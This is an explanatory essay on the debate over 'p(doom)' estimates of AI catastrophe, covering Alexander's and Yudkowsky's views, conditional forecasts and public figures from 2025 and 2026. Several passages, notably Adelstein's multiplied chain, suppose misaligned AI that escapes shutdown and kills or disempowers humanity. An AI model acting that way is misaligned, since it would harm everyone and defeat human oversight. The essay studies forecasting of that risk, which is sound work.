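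Alexander answers the complaint that a number claims too much knowledge by arguing, much as Keynes did, that a probability doesn't specify how much evidence lies behind it. The same is true of answers given in words. He would say "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of studies have examined, and also if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever suggested. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

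He also thinks the best forecasters' numbers should be called probabilities. Samotsvety, a team with an outstanding record, might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. An oil trader who relies on such figures will do better over time than one who picks numbers at random. If someone insists that 17% isn't really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

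The trader's profits come from many short-range forecasts, so the argument gives less support to a forecast about extinction. Alexander accepts that people should be less confident in probabilities about AI than in those about politics. He still prefers to give a number, because anyone who thinks about the question already knows something relevant. For example, most technologies don't destroy the world, but AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

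His argument is weaker for the smallest probabilities. He recommends percentages because they offer about a hundred options, while words offer only four or five. But rounded to whole percentages, a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival and a 1 in 100 million chance are both zero.

### Yudkowsky's case against p(doom)

Yudkowsky wishes people would stop asking for p(doom), though many associate it with him. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he explains why. He wrote that he had spent two decades telling people not to trade made-up AI arrival dates at parties, and just as they seemed to be listening, they began to trade p(doom) instead.

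In 2008 he refused to estimate the odds mainly because they were unstable and depended on his own choices. Most of his newer reasons concern what happens when people exchange numbers. An overall figure leaves out how the risk depends on what people do. Two people can give the same figure while expecting very different things, and most people lack the training in calibration to give a meaningful one. He thinks the number mainly serves "as some sort of weird astrological sign". He also avoids such figures in his own thinking, because forcing vague intuitions into log-odds might damage the intuitions.

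The LessWrong user Orthonormal told Yudkowsky that p(doom) was a predictable result of his post "Death with Dignity", which had measured success in log-odds. Yudkowsky replied that the post was about changing the log-odds and was not meant to give an absolute number. That is true, although the post did describe the chance of survival as about 0%. Another LessWrong user had written "p(DOOM)" by 2010, so the phrase is older than the post.

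The same post quotes Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, who declined to give an interviewer his p(doom). He wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and he thought asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The LessWrong user 1a3orn, who also dislikes p(doom), replied that this question doesn't specify whose policy, and that several measures that are each inadequate might be enough together. Others pointed out that no policy guarantees survival, so the question needs a probability too. One compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. A defender of the question answered that if somebody asks how to fix a door, we tell them to replace the hinge without adding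 the probability that this will work.

### What people gain and lose by exchanging numbers

Several commenters on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* thought that he underrated numbers. One asked why he didn't discuss their obvious benefits, such as letting people check whether their beliefs are consistent. The commenter who used the example of the aliens made such a check possible. He multiplied his chances for five steps to an AI takeover and got about 1%, then lowered this to about 1 in 10,000 because fears of AI resemble the thinking of doomsday cults and because detailed predictions about the distant future have a bad record. Those two general reasons therefore have to supply about 6.5 bits of evidence, more than many people would grant them. Readers couldn't have noticed this if he had called the risk "very low" both before and after the adjustment.

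Another commenter uses such numbers to choose between plans. Suppose a safety team can prepare for a world in which the leading AI company can slow down, or for one in which it can't. The team gives the first world a 30% chance and thinks its work there would cut the risk from 30% to 20%. It gives the second a 70% chance but thinks its work there would cut the risk only from 60% to 57%. The expected reductions are 3 percentage points (0.3 × 10) and 2.1 points (0.7 × 3), so the team should prepare for the first world, even though it is less likely. This calculation uses conditional estimates, which Yudkowsky also wanted, and doesn't require an overall p(doom).

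An overall figure doesn't show what the speaker means by "doom", which can refer to an AI takeover, human extinction, or the loss of everything valuable in the future. One commenter described people who say 45% when they give extinction a 20% chance and takeover a 50% chance. A listener who assumes that doom means extinction will think these people put extinction at 45%, more than double their actual estimate. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, adds that some people include nuclear war and climate change, and recommends describing the event in full or using ordinary language.

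Two people can also give the same number for different reasons. A commenter compared this to people who share only the average of their data. If both say "seven", they will think they agree, though one may have 7, 7 and 7 and the other 1 and 13. Before the exchange, they were at least aware that they knew nothing about each other's data.

Stating a number can also divide people into camps. 1a3orn complained that people often say to ignore anyone whose p(doom) they find too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI safety researchers quote high figures partly to show their commitment to the cause, which would make those figures less reliable as estimates of the risk.

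*In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that the number is of little use between two people who know the subject, but argues that it helps with everybody else. If someone answers 80%, they already see the danger and the conversation can turn to what they should do about it, whereas someone who answers less than 1% may need to hear the arguments first. A rough answer is enough for this purpose. In a debate hosted by Shapira, the physicist Max Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball gave one below 0.1%. The audience learned from this that the two disagreed about the danger itself, not just about how to regulate AI.

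### How the condition changes the number

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the conditional forecast that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. They don't claim that somebody will build it, and they ask governments to make sure that nobody does.

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, criticised the book and put his own p(doom) at 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that somebody will build superintelligent agents and a 30% chance that ordinary training will fail to align them. He then gave a 30% chance that better alignment methods will fail too, a 40% chance that people won't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it could kill or disempower everyone:

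0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.026, or 2.6%.

Comparing this 2.6% with the near-certainty in the book's title would be unfair, because the two forecasts assume different things. If somebody does build superintelligence, Adelstein's figure rises only to 2.9%. If they also use present methods, his estimated chance of finding better ones no longer applies, and the figure becomes 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80, or 9.6%. If nobody reacts to near misses either, it becomes 24%. Most of the remaining disagreement is over his estimate of a 70% chance that ordinary training will work. If that estimate were 5%, the 24% would become 76%.

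A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread warned against relying on an estimate that assumes developers will keep using present methods. The commenter argued that methods will have changed by the time developers can build superintelligence, so such an estimate may greatly overstate the risk, and people will quote it as an unconditional forecast.

What an estimate should be conditional on depends on how it will be used. One reader of AI Snake Oil gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If we are sure to deflect it, the overall risk is close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that we needn't deflect it. To decide whether to act, we need to know the risk if we do nothing. The reader thought that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Another reader replied that a factory farmer also wants his cows to stay alive, but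 this doesn't make him treat them well. In any case, a forecaster can choose a baseline, such as "companies do only what makes their products sell".

Some people refuse to give a p(doom) because the outcome depends on what humanity chooses to do. Yudkowsky gave a similar reason in 2008. Both are better arguments for giving a separate estimate for each choice than for giving none. The argument is strongest for someone like the American or Chinese president, who might change the chance a great deal.

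### When the exact figure matters

Suppose a catastrophe would cost a million units, on whatever scale a government uses to compare harms. A measure is worth taking if it costs less than a million times the amount by which it reduces the probability of the catastrophe. Here are two imaginary measures.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worthwhile if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
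| Independent safety tests | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| A ten-year halt | 100,000 | 50% | 20% |

The government should pay for the tests whether the risk is 10% or 90%, so it would waste time arguing over which figure is right. The halt is justified at 90% but not at 10%. Paying for the tests is a close decision at around 1% and a clear waste of money at 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor chose those two figures to show why an unreliable estimate matters.

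This table assumes that a measure removes the same share of the risk however large the risk is. People who disagree about the danger usually also disagree about what share a measure would remove. Suppose Maria puts the risk at 90% and thinks a halt would lower it only to 85%, because somebody would break the agreement. Tom puts it at 12% and thinks a halt would lower it to 1%. The halt is worth 50,000 units to Maria and 110,000 to Tom. If it costs 100,000 units, Tom should support it and Maria should oppose it, although most people who knew only their overall figures would guess the opposite.

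Their overall figures also depend on whether they expect the halt to happen. If Tom gives it a 90% chance, his overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12%, or 2.1%. If he gives it a 10% chance, his overall risk is 10.9%. His view of AI and his reason to vote for a halt are the same in both cases.

An overall estimate is the right one for decisions that don't affect the outcome. Suppose a young woman can save a dollar now and have three dollars when she retires, if humanity survives until then. If a dollar is worth as much to her at either age, she should save as long as the chance of survival is above one in three, which means a p(doom) below about 67%. She should save if her p(doom) is 10% and spend if it is 90%, but if it is close to 67%, the exact figure matters. Her saving won't affect whether humanity survives, so her estimate should account for everything that governments and companies are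 likely to do.

### Figures in the news, 2025 and 2026

In public debate, people mostly give overall figures, often without saying what they measure. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. Listeners can't tell whether this meant extinction, a dictatorship or a very long economic crisis.

People can show that they disagree about the risk from AI without giving numbers. In September 2026, Axios reported, AI researchers publicly acknowledged that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous. His sentence ranks AI above nuclear weapons and engineered diseases without giving a probability. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic and founder of AMI Labs, called any estimate a wild guess but said that doom from AI was much less likely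 than a nuclear holocaust.

Axios also listed estimates of 10% to 25% from Amodei, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is reporting a gut feeling. The article put Yampolskiy's estimate at 99.99%, four fewer nines than in TechRadar's version. Few readers would notice that this makes survival 10,000 times as likely.

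Musk and Hinton are a more useful example, because they give similar figures but have taken different positions. Musk's company builds some of the most powerful AI systems, and he has said that the likely benefits outweigh the risk. In October 2025 Hinton signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. A 20% chance of disaster is compatible with both positions, because support for a prohibition also depends on how much someone thinks it would reduce the danger and what they think humanity would lose by waiting.
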